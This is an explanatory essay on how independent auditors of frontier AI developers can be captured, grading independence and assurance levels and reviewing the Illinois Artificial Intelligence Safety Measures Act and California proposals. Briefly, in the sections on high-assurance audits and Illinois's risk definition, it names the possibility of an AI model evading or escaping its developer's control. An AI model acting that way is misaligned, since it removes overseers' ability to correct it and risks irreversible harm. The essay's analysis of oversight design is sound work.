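# Moderate independence for auditors of AI developers, and how to guard it against capture

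## What auditor independence is and how auditors are captured

Auditor independence is an auditor's freedom to reach and report a conclusion about an organisation without bending to that organisation's interests. The concept comes from financial accounting, where outside accountants check the figures that companies publish for investors. It now matters for artificial intelligence too, because the companies that build AI models (developers, or frontier developers if their models are among the most capable) have begun to let outsiders check their safety claims. Often the developer chooses those outsiders, pays them and decides what they may see. An auditor is captured when it starts, gradually or suddenly, to favour the interests of the party it should be checking.

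### What an audit examines, and who does it

An audit of an AI developer checks its safety claims and practices against stated criteria. It is done by someone other than the developer's product staff, using non-public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into verifying particular claims, such as the amount of computing power used in a training run, and evaluating the developer's systems and practices against standards. It recommends that auditors cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of a model, unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. Many of its authors work for organisations that test or audit AI, so they have a stake in the practice they recommend, but the definition is usable.

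An evaluation is narrower than an audit. It tests what a model can do or tends to do, for instance whether it can write working attack code. An audit may include that test and also check whether customers receive the same model the auditor tested, and whether managers followed the company's own rule for releasing it.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by object (a developer's governance, its security, or the model itself) and by step (developing the audit, collecting the evidence, and judging it). The steps matter for independence because a developer can influence one without influencing the others. For example, the developer may pick the tests even when the auditor is completely free to judge the results.

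People often classify audits as first-, second- or third-party. In a first-party audit, the developer's own staff do the work. In a second-party audit, the developer hires outsiders under contract. In a third-party audit, the outsiders have no obligations to the developer, as with a public body, a state-appointed auditor or an academic group. Stein and colleagues use much the same categories without numbering them. The numbered terms can mislead because their meanings vary. In quality management, a second-party audit usually means a customer inspecting a supplier, and Brundage and colleagues call an auditor "third-party" even when the developer pays. It is safer to ask who appoints the auditor, who pays and who can stop publication.

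Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit departments insufficiently independent, even when they have some freedom from the product teams. They also doubt that most governments could build and keep the expertise to do all the auditing themselves. Under moderate independence, which falls between the two, the developer may still pay for the audit and protect its secrets, but it cannot decide or suppress the auditor's findings. Independence is separate from an audit's assurance level, which is how much confidence the audit justifies.

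### Independence in fact and in appearance

An auditor is independent in fact when the client's interests do not influence its judgement. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, calls this "independence of mind". Since nobody can directly observe an auditor's state of mind, the SEC, which regulates US securities markets, also tests for independence in appearance. An auditor fails this test if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially. For AI, the test has to replace the reasonable investor with any informed outsider, because people who own no shares in a developer may bear the harm.

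An auditor who owns shares in a developer may still write a severe and accurate report, while another with no tie that any register would show may have come to believe whatever the developer's engineers say in informal conversation. Rules can address shareholdings far more easily than this kind of trust. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that the US accounting profession tended to respond to crises with cosmetic changes. In the 1980s it set up new committees and intensified peer review rather than adopting firmer standards or threatening discipline.

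### From regulators to private auditors

Economists first applied the idea of capture to regulators. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, since each firm has much to gain from a favourable rule and each member of the public has little to gain from fighting it. Moore and colleagues apply to auditing a related theory that well-connected groups take control of policy piece by piece, each in its own field. In June 2000 the SEC proposed to ban accounting firms from selling certain other services to their audit clients. Such services had grown to 66 percent of the major firms' revenues by 1999. The firms lobbied hard and increased their political donations, members of Congress pressured the SEC, and the final rule let the consulting continue as long as companies disclosed what they paid.

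A private auditor can be captured without any lobbying. A regulator usually has legal powers and does not depend on one firm's business, but the organisations that auditors examine hire them, pay them and can fire them, as Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein pointed out in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1997). In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology reviewed several proposals for outside checks on AI, from certifying organisations to assessors working inside the companies, and warned that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

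### Channels of capture

Money is the most obvious way to capture an auditor. A fee that does not depend on the result removes a crude incentive, but Brundage and colleagues note that the auditor may still expect future work to depend on a favourable finding. Suppose an auditor discovers in March that a developer skipped a test it had promised to run, and knows that the developer will award the contract for its next model in May. The auditor then has a reason to play down the skipped test, even if nobody mentions the contract.

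The developer's choice of auditor can affect an audit before anyone has found anything. A company that may pick among several firms can choose the most lenient, and the firms know this. Moore and colleagues report that, in financial auditing, companies become more likely to switch auditors after a critical report. Some auditors also offer a low first fee ("low-balling") to win a client who may become profitable later. Moore and colleagues concede that there is only indirect evidence that hiring and firing lowers audit quality. An AI developer might ask three evaluators how they would measure a model's skill at hacking and hire the one whose test is easiest to pass, even if all three would report their results honestly.

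AI auditors' need for continued access to models has no close parallel in accounting, where US law requires listed companies to give some auditor access. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, developers took part in audits voluntarily and evaluators depended on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. A charity that takes no money from a developer can therefore have as much to lose as a paid firm, because if it publishes something awkward about one model, it may not get access to the next one before its public release.

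Friendships and career prospects can also compromise an auditor's independence. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, predicted that these auditors would get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise people who had become "almost your friends". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". But Chiodo also insisted that auditors need access to people more than to documents, so keeping them at a distance can make audits worse. Auditors may also hope to work for the companies they audit, and one who interviews a developer's head of safety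 this year may apply to the same person for a job next year.

A developer can mislead an auditor who relies on it for information, even if the auditor is independent in every other respect. In the lightest audits that Brundage and colleagues describe, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect an undisclosed training run. A developer could also hand over the logs of nine test runs and leave out a tenth that went badly, and the auditor would truthfully report that the logs showed no problem. Strictly speaking, this is deception. It becomes capture when the auditor gets used to the arrangement and stops asking for missing logs.

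A shared outlook is harder to spot because it can arise without pressure from the client. There are few experts, and Brundage and colleagues observe that many hold shares in frontier developers. If the whole field assumes that danger lies in released models, an auditor may never think to ask about a stronger model that only the developer's own researchers use.

### When silence pays: DeAngelo's argument

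In 1981 the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo gave the standard economic account of how future fees can compromise an auditor's independence. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) sets out her reasoning. An auditor learns a client's business during the first audit, so later audits cost less. Competing auditors foresee this saving and bid the first fee down below cost. The winner expects to recover the loss in later years, when fees exceed costs, but can't if the client leaves unexpectedly. The client can therefore put pressure on the auditor by threatening to leave. But the auditor also earns income from other clients, who may leave if they learn that it has cheated. DeAngelo treated this income as a "collateral bond" and concluded that larger audit firms would be more independent.

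The argument fits into one inequality. Take an adverse finding, meaning a conclusion that the developer's claim is false or its practice falls short. Keeping silent about it pays when

*p* × *V* > *q* × *L*

The figures below are invented for illustration. An auditor has yearly revenue of $5 million, of which $1 million comes from auditing one developer, a fee share of 20 percent. The fee is realistic, since Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit lasting several months costs $1 million or more.

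| Quantity | Symbol | Illustrative figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an adverse finding loses the client | *p* | 40% |
| Value of the client's future work | *V* | $2 million |
| Chance that someone discovers the silence | *q* | 5% |
| Loss to the auditor on discovery | *L* | $10 million |

Honesty has an expected cost of 0.40 × $2 million, or $0.8 million. Silence has an expected cost of 0.05 × $10 million, or $0.5 million, so silence is cheaper. The two costs are equal if the chance of discovery rises to 8 percent. At 10 percent, silence costs $1 million and honesty is cheaper. A designer can also lower the chance of losing the client. If it falls below 25 percent, honesty is cheaper even when the chance of discovery is 5 percent.

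*L* reflects the collateral bond. The auditor's other clients pay it $4 million a year, so a loss of $10 million equals two and a half years of their fees. A smaller auditor that earned only $1 million a year from other clients would, at the same ratio, have $2.5 million to lose, and honesty would not be cheaper for it even with a 30 percent chance of discovery.

Evidence from accounting supports the argument less than one might expect. In *Does Size Matter?*, Reynolds and Francis (2000) studied the local offices of the five largest US accounting firms, because a client who is trivial to the whole firm can matter a great deal to one office. Among 2,439 companies in possible financial distress, those that made up more of their office's business were more likely to receive a formal warning that they might not survive the year. Reynolds and Francis found no sign of leniency towards important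 clients and concluded that fear for reputation had made auditors stricter with them. They used sales as a stand-in for fees and assumed that auditors judge small clients objectively. Francis, who held a professorship named after the accounting firm KPMG, sent the paper to the SEC while it was considering its limits on consulting. None of that refutes the result, but it comes from a business in which, by the paper's own example, one lawsuit over a giant client could cost an accounting firm more than its global revenue. AI auditing has no comparable history of litigation, and its *q* × *L* may well be much smaller.

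Simunic and Stein objected that DeAngelo's argument was mechanical and that nobody had demonstrated the learning curve behind it. The inequality doesn't depend on that curve, since a client can be worth keeping for other reasons, but it has other limitations. It treats the audit firm as a single person, although the whole career of the employee in charge of an account may depend on keeping it. It has no term for harm to the public. It assumes that an auditor either reports a problem or stays silent, when an auditor can also soften a sentence or move a finding to an appendix. It also assumes that the auditor's other clients want a strict auditor. If they are rival developers who would also like lenient reports, the auditor may lose very little business when they learn of its leniency.

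DeAngelo defined audit quality as the chance that an auditor will discover a breach and report it. The inequality covers only the reporting, but an auditor under the client's influence may never discover the breach.

### Bias without intent

Cook (1950), a regulator, warned in a speech about the SEC's rules for accountants that influences on judgement are most dangerous when the accountant does not notice them. Moore and colleagues describe a process of "moral seduction", in which pressures on professionals build up gradually without their noticing, and suggestions of bias sound to them like slander from ignorant outsiders. Moore and colleagues think deliberate corruption is probably the exception.

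Unconscious bias can still lead to deliberate concealment. Moore and colleagues imagine an auditor who lets a borderline accounting practice pass in the first year. In the second year, the client goes slightly too far, and the auditor overlooks it because objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. In the third year, the auditor approves a clear violation and hopes the client will correct it. By the fourth year, the auditor and client are working together to hide what happened in the earlier years.

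Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested for such bias in 139 auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms. Each read five cases that the accounting rules did not clearly settle. Auditors whose instructions named the company as their employer approved its accounting 29 percent of the time, against 21 percent for those told to imagine working for an outside investor. The gap is modest, but no real client was involved, and the participants had reason to be on their guard because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had audited Enron. Research on highly experienced auditors, summarised by the Smith School of Business, found that pressure from the client and from the auditor's own firm both reduced auditors' scrutiny of aggressive accounting.

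In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues recruited members of the public, most of them young adults, and made half of them agents for the buyer or the seller of a fictional company. Each agent then gave the experimenters a private valuation, with a bonus for coming close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Sellers' agents averaged $17.6 million and buyers' agents $9.8 million. The buyers' agents believed their role had lowered their figure by about $0.13 million, but they were $4.2 million below the experts. These private valuations did not differ significantly between agents who received a fixed fee, a share of the gain or a chance of future business. In a third experiment, spending a few minutes getting acquainted with the client made no significant difference either.

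These null results should be treated with some caution, because each experiment had only 56 agents in six groups and may have missed a moderate effect, and a short chat is a poor substitute for years of working together. Still, agents on a fixed fee gave slanted figures even though they had nothing to gain from doing so. Changing how auditors are paid may therefore leave some of the bias in place if they still feel that they work for the developer.

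Penalties have a similar limit. They can deter an auditor from knowingly staying silent, but they have little effect on one who sincerely believes the report. Moore and colleagues put more hope in making auditors answer quickly, within their own firm, to experts whose respect they need and whose opinion they cannot predict. Arthur Andersen had such a group, but the firm's leaders overruled it on Enron.

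Unconscious bias is also hard to prove. At hearings in 2000, the SEC's commissioners looked for an email or memo showing that consulting work had corrupted an audit, and the industry's lobbyists replied that there was no evidence of even one tainted audit. Moore and colleagues argue that a biased auditor may never write such a memo, because they have no corrupt intent to record. If someone suspects that an AI auditor favors a developer, they would probably learn more by having a second team repeat part of the work (a back-check) than by reading the auditor's correspondence.

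## Choosing the degree of independence

Nobody can observe an auditor's bias directly, so whoever designs an audit has to limit the developer's means of influencing the auditor. The more of these the developer keeps, the less independent the auditor is. Professional codes mostly treat independence as something an auditor either has or lacks. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading it from 0, for self-review, to 3, for an auditor who is appointed and paid by another party and has enforceable rights of access.

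### From internal audit to public inspectorate

An internal audit function is a team inside a company that checks its governance, risk management and controls and reports to the board of directors. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argued for such teams partly because dangerous capabilities can emerge in a model without anyone noticing. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) described how they might operate. The head of the team proposes a plan, the board approves it, and the auditors examine models, the systems around them (such as access controls) or how managers decide on releases. They can see more than almost any outsider. But the developer hires and pays them, can dismiss them and decides whether anyone else reads their reports, and Schuett warned that senior management can capture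 them. Gomez and colleagues expect outsourcing the whole function to ease worries about independence but weaken security somewhat. Even then, the outside firm would report to the developer's board, which could replace it.

A developer can instead hire an outside firm under an ordinary contract to report to others. It still chooses the firm, sets the scope, limits access and can end the contract, and a confidentiality clause may let it block publication. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised at least this much. In September 2026 they signed a White House accord that President Trump called "morally binding", though *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reported that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. They have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but *White House says AI labs will hire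 auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires. Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter definitions, but without them a developer could keep its promise by hiring a friendly consultancy for two weeks.

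Contract terms can protect a hired firm. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with more than 100 signatories, several of whom run organisations that would do the work. The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control, the same access as a developer's highly privileged employees, and direct contact with its board. Evaluators could publish their findings after a time-limited redaction of sensitive material. Their payment could not depend on their findings, and their funding would have to continue even if those findings were unflattering. The developer would still choose the evaluator. Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, as they describe it, does not distinguish this arrangement from an ordinary contract, because the developer pays in both cases. The scale is therefore too coarse for comparing contracts.

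If a regulator or insurer appoints and pays the auditor, the developer can no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work. Stein and colleagues expect publicly appointed auditors to compete for reappointment on quality, but they describe this independence as only potential because many such auditors currently have conflicts of interest, for instance from consulting. The developer still controls access to the computers, documents and staff the auditor needs, unless the auditor has a legal right of access.

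A public inspectorate employs its own auditors and can use legal powers to demand information. In US aviation, public bodies do much of the work of developing tests and collecting and judging evidence. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only checks the auditors. Even under a public inspectorate, a developer knows its models better than the inspectors do, decides which records to create, and can lobby for weaker rules.

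### A yes-or-no test of moderate independence

Five questions make the definition of moderate independence easier to apply to a contract:

1. Can the developer pick an auditor whom nobody else has approved?
2. Can it dismiss the auditor, or withhold the fee, before the auditor has reported?
3. Can it starve the auditor of necessary access without the report's readers finding out?
4. Can it edit the auditor's conclusions?
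5. Can it silence the auditor, so that the conclusions reach nobody outside the company who could act on them?

An arrangement is moderately independent if all five answers are no. The table gives typical answers for each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Developer pays | Pick | Dismiss | Starve | Edit | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit function | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
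| Outside firm, ordinary contract | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Often |
| Outside firm, protected terms | Yes | No, if a third party approves auditors | No | No | No | No |
| Auditor appointed and paid by others | No | No | No | Yes, unless it has a right of access | No | No |
| Public inspectorate | No | No | No | No, if its powers are adequate | No | No |

The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions would rule out evaluators that developers own or do other significant business with. But they do not require a third party to approve the evaluator, so an arrangement that met only these conditions would fail on the first question. This matters because editorial control is of little use to an auditor who does not want to look hard for problems.

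A developer can deny an auditor adequate access without openly refusing it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers said they were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Researchers often had to share one connection to the model and quickly reached its usage limit. The developer may have been in a hurry, but the auditor still learns just as little. Under the third question, a developer may refuse access to protect a secret, as long as the report records the refusal. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw an adverse inference when a developer refuses without adequate justification, as financial auditing standards already allow.

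An auditor who can speak freely only to the developer's board fails the fifth question, because the board is part of the developer. An auditor who can send a full report to a regulator passes, even if the public sees only a summary.

None of the five questions covers the next contract, so an adverse finding can still cost the auditor future work.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The confidence that an audit justifies also depends on how much the auditors examined. Brundage and colleagues divide that confidence into four AI Assurance Levels. They describe their cost estimates as loose and very uncertain.

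| Level | Duration | Typical access | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an interface; the company's written statements; a little non-public information | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate assurance | At least several months | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and testing logs; safety documents; interviews across departments | $1 million or more |
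| 3, high assurance | Several years | The full internals of all models; training data; any system, process or decision the auditors want to examine | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high assurance | Continuous | All of the above, with tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections of buildings | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors run their own tests. They can detect dangerous capabilities that standard methods bring out, basic failures of safeguards, and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its documents. They cannot detect capabilities that only skilled prompting would reveal, differences between the documents and what staff do, or intentional concealment. They might truthfully conclude, for example, that three weeks of testing had produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

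At level 2, auditors repeat a sample of the developer's own evaluations and check that customers receive the model they tested. This lets them detect negligence, cherry-picked results and policies that staff ignore. If a developer hands over nine good test runs and withholds a bad one, the auditors have a fair chance of noticing. They will still miss problems outside their sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud, because they assume that the sample is representative and that nobody is deceiving them.

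Level 3 auditors do not make that assumption. They follow major decisions as managers make them and track how the developer uses its computing power, so that a large secret training run would show up as unexplained use. They can detect most concealment, but not tampered hardware, compromised monitoring tools or collusion between several parties.

Level 4 is for readers who expect the developer to cheat whenever it can. Several independently selected teams use hardware checks and unannounced inspections to find even fairly small hidden training runs. They could still miss a completely new evasion technique or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography. Brundage and colleagues borrowed this level from arms control and intend it for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

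They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered only level 1 achievable immediately. They expected level 2 to become feasible by the middle of the year and thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

Brundage and colleagues set conditions on the auditor's independence at each level. At level 1, the auditor makes standard conflict-of-interest disclosures. Level 2 adds accreditation, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, revenue from a range of clients, and disclosed terms of engagement. At level 3, someone other than the developer must fund the audit, and an oversight body receives the unredacted report and can inspect the audit itself. At level 4, they think government involvement is probably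 necessary. Moderate independence therefore corresponds to level 2.

DeAngelo's argument suggests a reason for changing who pays the auditor at level 3. If the developer paid, an auditor with a multi-year contract worth several million dollars a year would have far more to lose from an adverse finding than one hired for three weeks. The auditors doing the deepest audits would then have the strongest financial temptation to avoid adverse findings.

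### When assurance and independence come apart

Assurance and independence need not rise together. Suppose an internal audit team has had full access to a developer's models, logs and staff for three years. It may know which safety tests the developer skipped, but its head reports to a board that wants the next model released by June. The team has the evidence for high assurance but very little independence, so outsiders have no good reason to rely on its published conclusion.

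The opposite mismatch occurs when a university group with a foundation grant tests a model for three weeks through an ordinary interface. The developer cannot edit the group's report or affect its salaries, and the group will publish whatever it finds. But it cannot find out about a more dangerous model that only the developer's researchers use. The group needs more access, and replacing it with an even more independent group would not provide that.

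Deep access can also produce weak evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence from 0 to 3 by who could have altered it undetected, and logs under the developer's control get only a 1, however many of them the auditor may read. The audit as a whole then gets the lowest of its grades. An auditor appointed and paid by a regulator would score 3 for who controls it, but would get a 1 overall if it relied on such logs. This rule is useful because it prevents a developer from advertising its best score. But it also gives the same overall grade to an auditor hired by the developer who uses those logs, although the appointed auditor has less reason to play down what they contain.

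Ghanem and Al-Bander were writing about AI agents, which auditors increasingly use as assistants, and they add a form of dependence that has nothing to do with money. If an auditor uses a model from the same family as the one under audit, both may miss the same faults. For *n* AI auditors whose misses have a correlation of ρ with one another, the number of truly independent opinions is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

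With a correlation of 0.5, nine such auditors are worth 1.8 independent opinions, and adding more never raises that above two. A firm could pass all five questions about the developer's influence and still share its model's blind spots.

### The case for stopping in the middle

A rule that excluded everyone with a past or present tie to a developer could leave some audits without a competent auditor, because few people can do this work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports that only a few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Developers would benefit from less demanding audits, but Brundage and colleagues reached a similar view, estimating that specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI evaluation. Apollo Research, one of the best-known evaluators, had about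 15 to 20.

Developers also have secrets to protect. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier AI companies, and every additional team with access to a model's internals is another possible source of leaks. This is a good reason to vet auditors and make them work on the developer's premises, but not to let the developer choose or pay them, since a government inspector with a security clearance may guard secrets better than a small private firm.

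The cost argument is weaker for the largest developers, because several million dollars a year is a minor expense for them. It matters more for small companies. Desai fears that expensive assessments could shut them out.

The argument from speed is better. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, and Krywko reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Stein and colleagues consider public tendering inflexible, whereas a developer can quickly hire a private firm with the right specialists. An inspectorate also needs a legislature willing to create it. Duball wrote in September 2026 that the US Congress was at an impasse and that President Trump opposed federal legislation. A developer and an auditor can sign a contract with protected terms without waiting for Congress or the president.

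### The case against, and risks that need more

A moderately independent audit may reassure people more than it should. Desai describes an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for a version of this problem in which auditors correctly find that the flagship product is well controlled but miss a riskier model elsewhere in the company. Protected terms can make the problem worse, because readers are more inclined to trust an auditor who had editorial control. Stating the scope and assurance level prominently would help careful readers, but it would do less to stop politicians from treating the existence of an audit as a reason not to legislate. The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories insist that embedded evaluation should add to other oversight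 and not replace it.

Stein and colleagues object to leaving certain tests to private auditors. They studied nine auditing regimes, mostly in the United States, and found that public bodies did more of the work where the risks were uncertain, outsiders could suffer serious harm, checking was costly and the information was sensitive. From this they derived a three-step procedure in which a designer assesses how critical an audit is by those four standards, identifies who has or could build the staff, skills and access to do it, and then chooses the auditor that fits both answers.

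Applying this procedure to AI, Stein and colleagues would divide the work between public bodies and private firms. Public bodies, together with experts they appoint, would run adversarial tests that concern critical risks, such as those to national security, and require access to a model's internals. Private firms under public oversight could audit governance and most aspects of security, and run standard benchmarks. Public bodies would need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States, where about 1,800 people do comparable work in aviation and 1,200 in medical devices.

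The case studies record who audits each industry but don't measure whether the audits work. Stein and colleagues assume that a regime is effective when the type of auditor suits the risks, and their conclusion depends on that assumption. It also depends heavily on how dangerous one thinks AI is. On a scale from 1 to 3 that combined risk with factors such as market concentration, they gave accounting 1.43, aviation 2.43 and nuclear plant cybersecurity 2.66. They gave advanced AI a range from 1.7, not far above accounting, to 2.86, above nuclear cybersecurity.

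Their argument is most convincing for tests of whether a model can help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The tests may contain dangerous information, and a government can supply classified knowledge that no private firm has. The same applies to the most serious tests of hacking ability. For all these tests, moderate independence is not enough, even if the hired firm is honest.

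Hidden training runs and powerful models that a developer uses only internally also require more independence, at least level 3 with funding from a source other than the developer. The developer may have strong reasons to conceal them, and a level 2 audit assumes that it is not doing so. Failures that could cause irreversible harm the first time they happen, such as a model escaping its developer's control, also require at least level 3 with outside funding. Fear for its reputation restrains an auditor only if someone can expose a bad audit in time, and the first proof that the auditor was too lenient about these failures might come after the harm is done.

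Moderate independence is better suited to claims that others can recheck later, such as whether managers followed their own release rule, whether a published benchmark score was accurate, or whether a safeguard against self-harm works in the product customers use. A developer could hire a firm on protected terms to audit these claims, while a government institute tests whether the same model provides help with weapons.

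## What laws, standards and agreements already require

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers, starting in 2028. Until then, American developers largely decide for themselves whether to let an auditor in and on what terms, although six companies have promised the White House they will hire one by the end of 2026.

### What Illinois auditors will check

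The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires some companies to hire a third party every year to audit them. The audit requirement covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It takes effect for each company on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the company first meets both conditions if that is later.

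The audit covers one section of the Act, which requires the developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. Emotional dependence on AI falls outside this definition, although Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors cover it.

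The framework must address ten topics, including the risks of models that the developer uses internally. But the developer sets its own thresholds for what counts as dangerous, so an auditor can truthfully report full compliance with a weak framework. For example, if a developer promises to test its models for hacking ability once a year, the auditor must check that the test took place but does not have to assess whether once a year is enough.

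The same section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an audit of the whole section should cover those statements too. This could make the auditor's job larger, because judging whether a developer misled the public by calling a model low-risk would require a close look at the test results. The audit does not have to cover the Act's rules on reporting safety incidents and protecting whistleblowers, which are in other sections.

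### Independence under the Illinois Act

Under the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, a developer may not hire an auditor if either "has a financial interest in the other party". The developer may pay the auditor, but it may not "condition any payment or the amount of any payment on the results". DLA Piper, a law firm that advises companies on AI rules, says in its alert *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) that the Act's provisions ensure that the auditor stays independent.

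The Act bars an auditor from having a "financial interest" in the developer but does not define the term. Since the Act allows the audit fee, the term probably refers to shares, loans and similar stakes, so an auditor that also sold the developer consulting services could argue that it had no such interest. The Act does not limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one developer, requires no cooling-off period, and lets the same firm audit the same developer indefinitely. It is also unclear whether an auditor's employee may own shares in the developer, because the ban applies to the firm, while the report need only name the staff involved and disclose their conflicts of interest.

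The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". US financial auditing has standards by that name, which require independence, and a court might decide that some of those rules also apply to AI auditors. No comparably settled standards exist for auditing frontier AI.

No public body approves the auditor, but the auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. A large accounting firm could therefore qualify by subcontracting to specialists. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns developers to expect few suitable candidates, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the Act requires.

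### Access to the developer's materials

Under the Act, the auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes to comply with it. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions help protect secrets, but an auditor without notes will find it hard to defend a disputed finding three months later, and a second auditor rechecking the work would have little to work from.

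The Act does not mention interviews with staff or direct testing of models. An auditor could argue that a model counts as "materials", but in practice the developer would initially decide what is necessary. The report must describe the audit's methodology and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed. It does not have to list what the developer refused to provide, so readers would learn of a refusal only if the auditor chose to mention it.

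### Who gets to read the report

The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary of the findings. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

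The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. The developer also writes the summary, so it can describe an awkward finding in the mildest terms that are not misleading, and most readers may never open the full report.

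As DLA Piper points out, no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The Illinois General Assembly exempted any unredacted copy held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so it evidently expected that officials might obtain one, perhaps during an investigation. The developer must keep its own copy for as long as it offers a frontier model and for five years afterwards. But officials would need a reason to investigate, and that reason may be in the redacted passages.

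A bill in the New York State Senate would avoid both problems. Officials could inspect the unredacted report on request. The auditor, which the bill calls a third-party verifier, would publish the summary within 60 days of finishing. New York's existing law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act, does not require audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

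### Dismissal and penalties in Illinois

The 30 days begin when the developer receives the report, and the Act does not stop the developer from dismissing the auditor before then. Suppose an auditor tells a developer in September 2028 that it released a model without a risk assessment its framework required. If the developer dismissed the auditor, it would still need an audit for that year, but it could hire another firm, which might miss the problem. It would not have to tell anyone about the first firm, and a confidentiality clause might keep that firm quiet. The Act's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of safety incidents, and do not clearly extend to an outside auditor's staff.

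Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. If a developer skips the required audit or breaks its own framework, a court can fine it up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million each time after that. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, those maximums are 0.2 and 0.6 percent of that revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a level 2 audit costs $1 million or more, so a developer that skipped its first audit might pay no more in fines than it saved. Bad publicity would probably deter a well-known company more than the fine would.

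The Act has no penalty for an auditor that does careless or dishonest work. Illinois keeps no register of auditors, so it cannot remove one for bad work. People harmed by a model cannot sue anyone under the Act, although they may have claims under other laws. In DeAngelo's terms, the Act does little to increase what a lenient auditor stands to lose.

### California's plan to supervise auditors

After several failed attempts to make developers hire auditors, California has concentrated on the auditors themselves. An early version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, would have required annual outside audits and sent the results to the attorney general, but the final law left this out. According to *SB 813*, an analysis dated 1 July 2026 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, no bill requiring independent audits of AI had yet become law in the state.

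The committee thought the main obstacle was that nobody had settled who may conduct audits and to what standards. It relied on a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" and asked for auditors who face legal consequences for misconduct. These groups represent companies that would have to undergo audits, so they may have had other reasons for opposing them. The criticism is still fair, and it applies to the Illinois Act.

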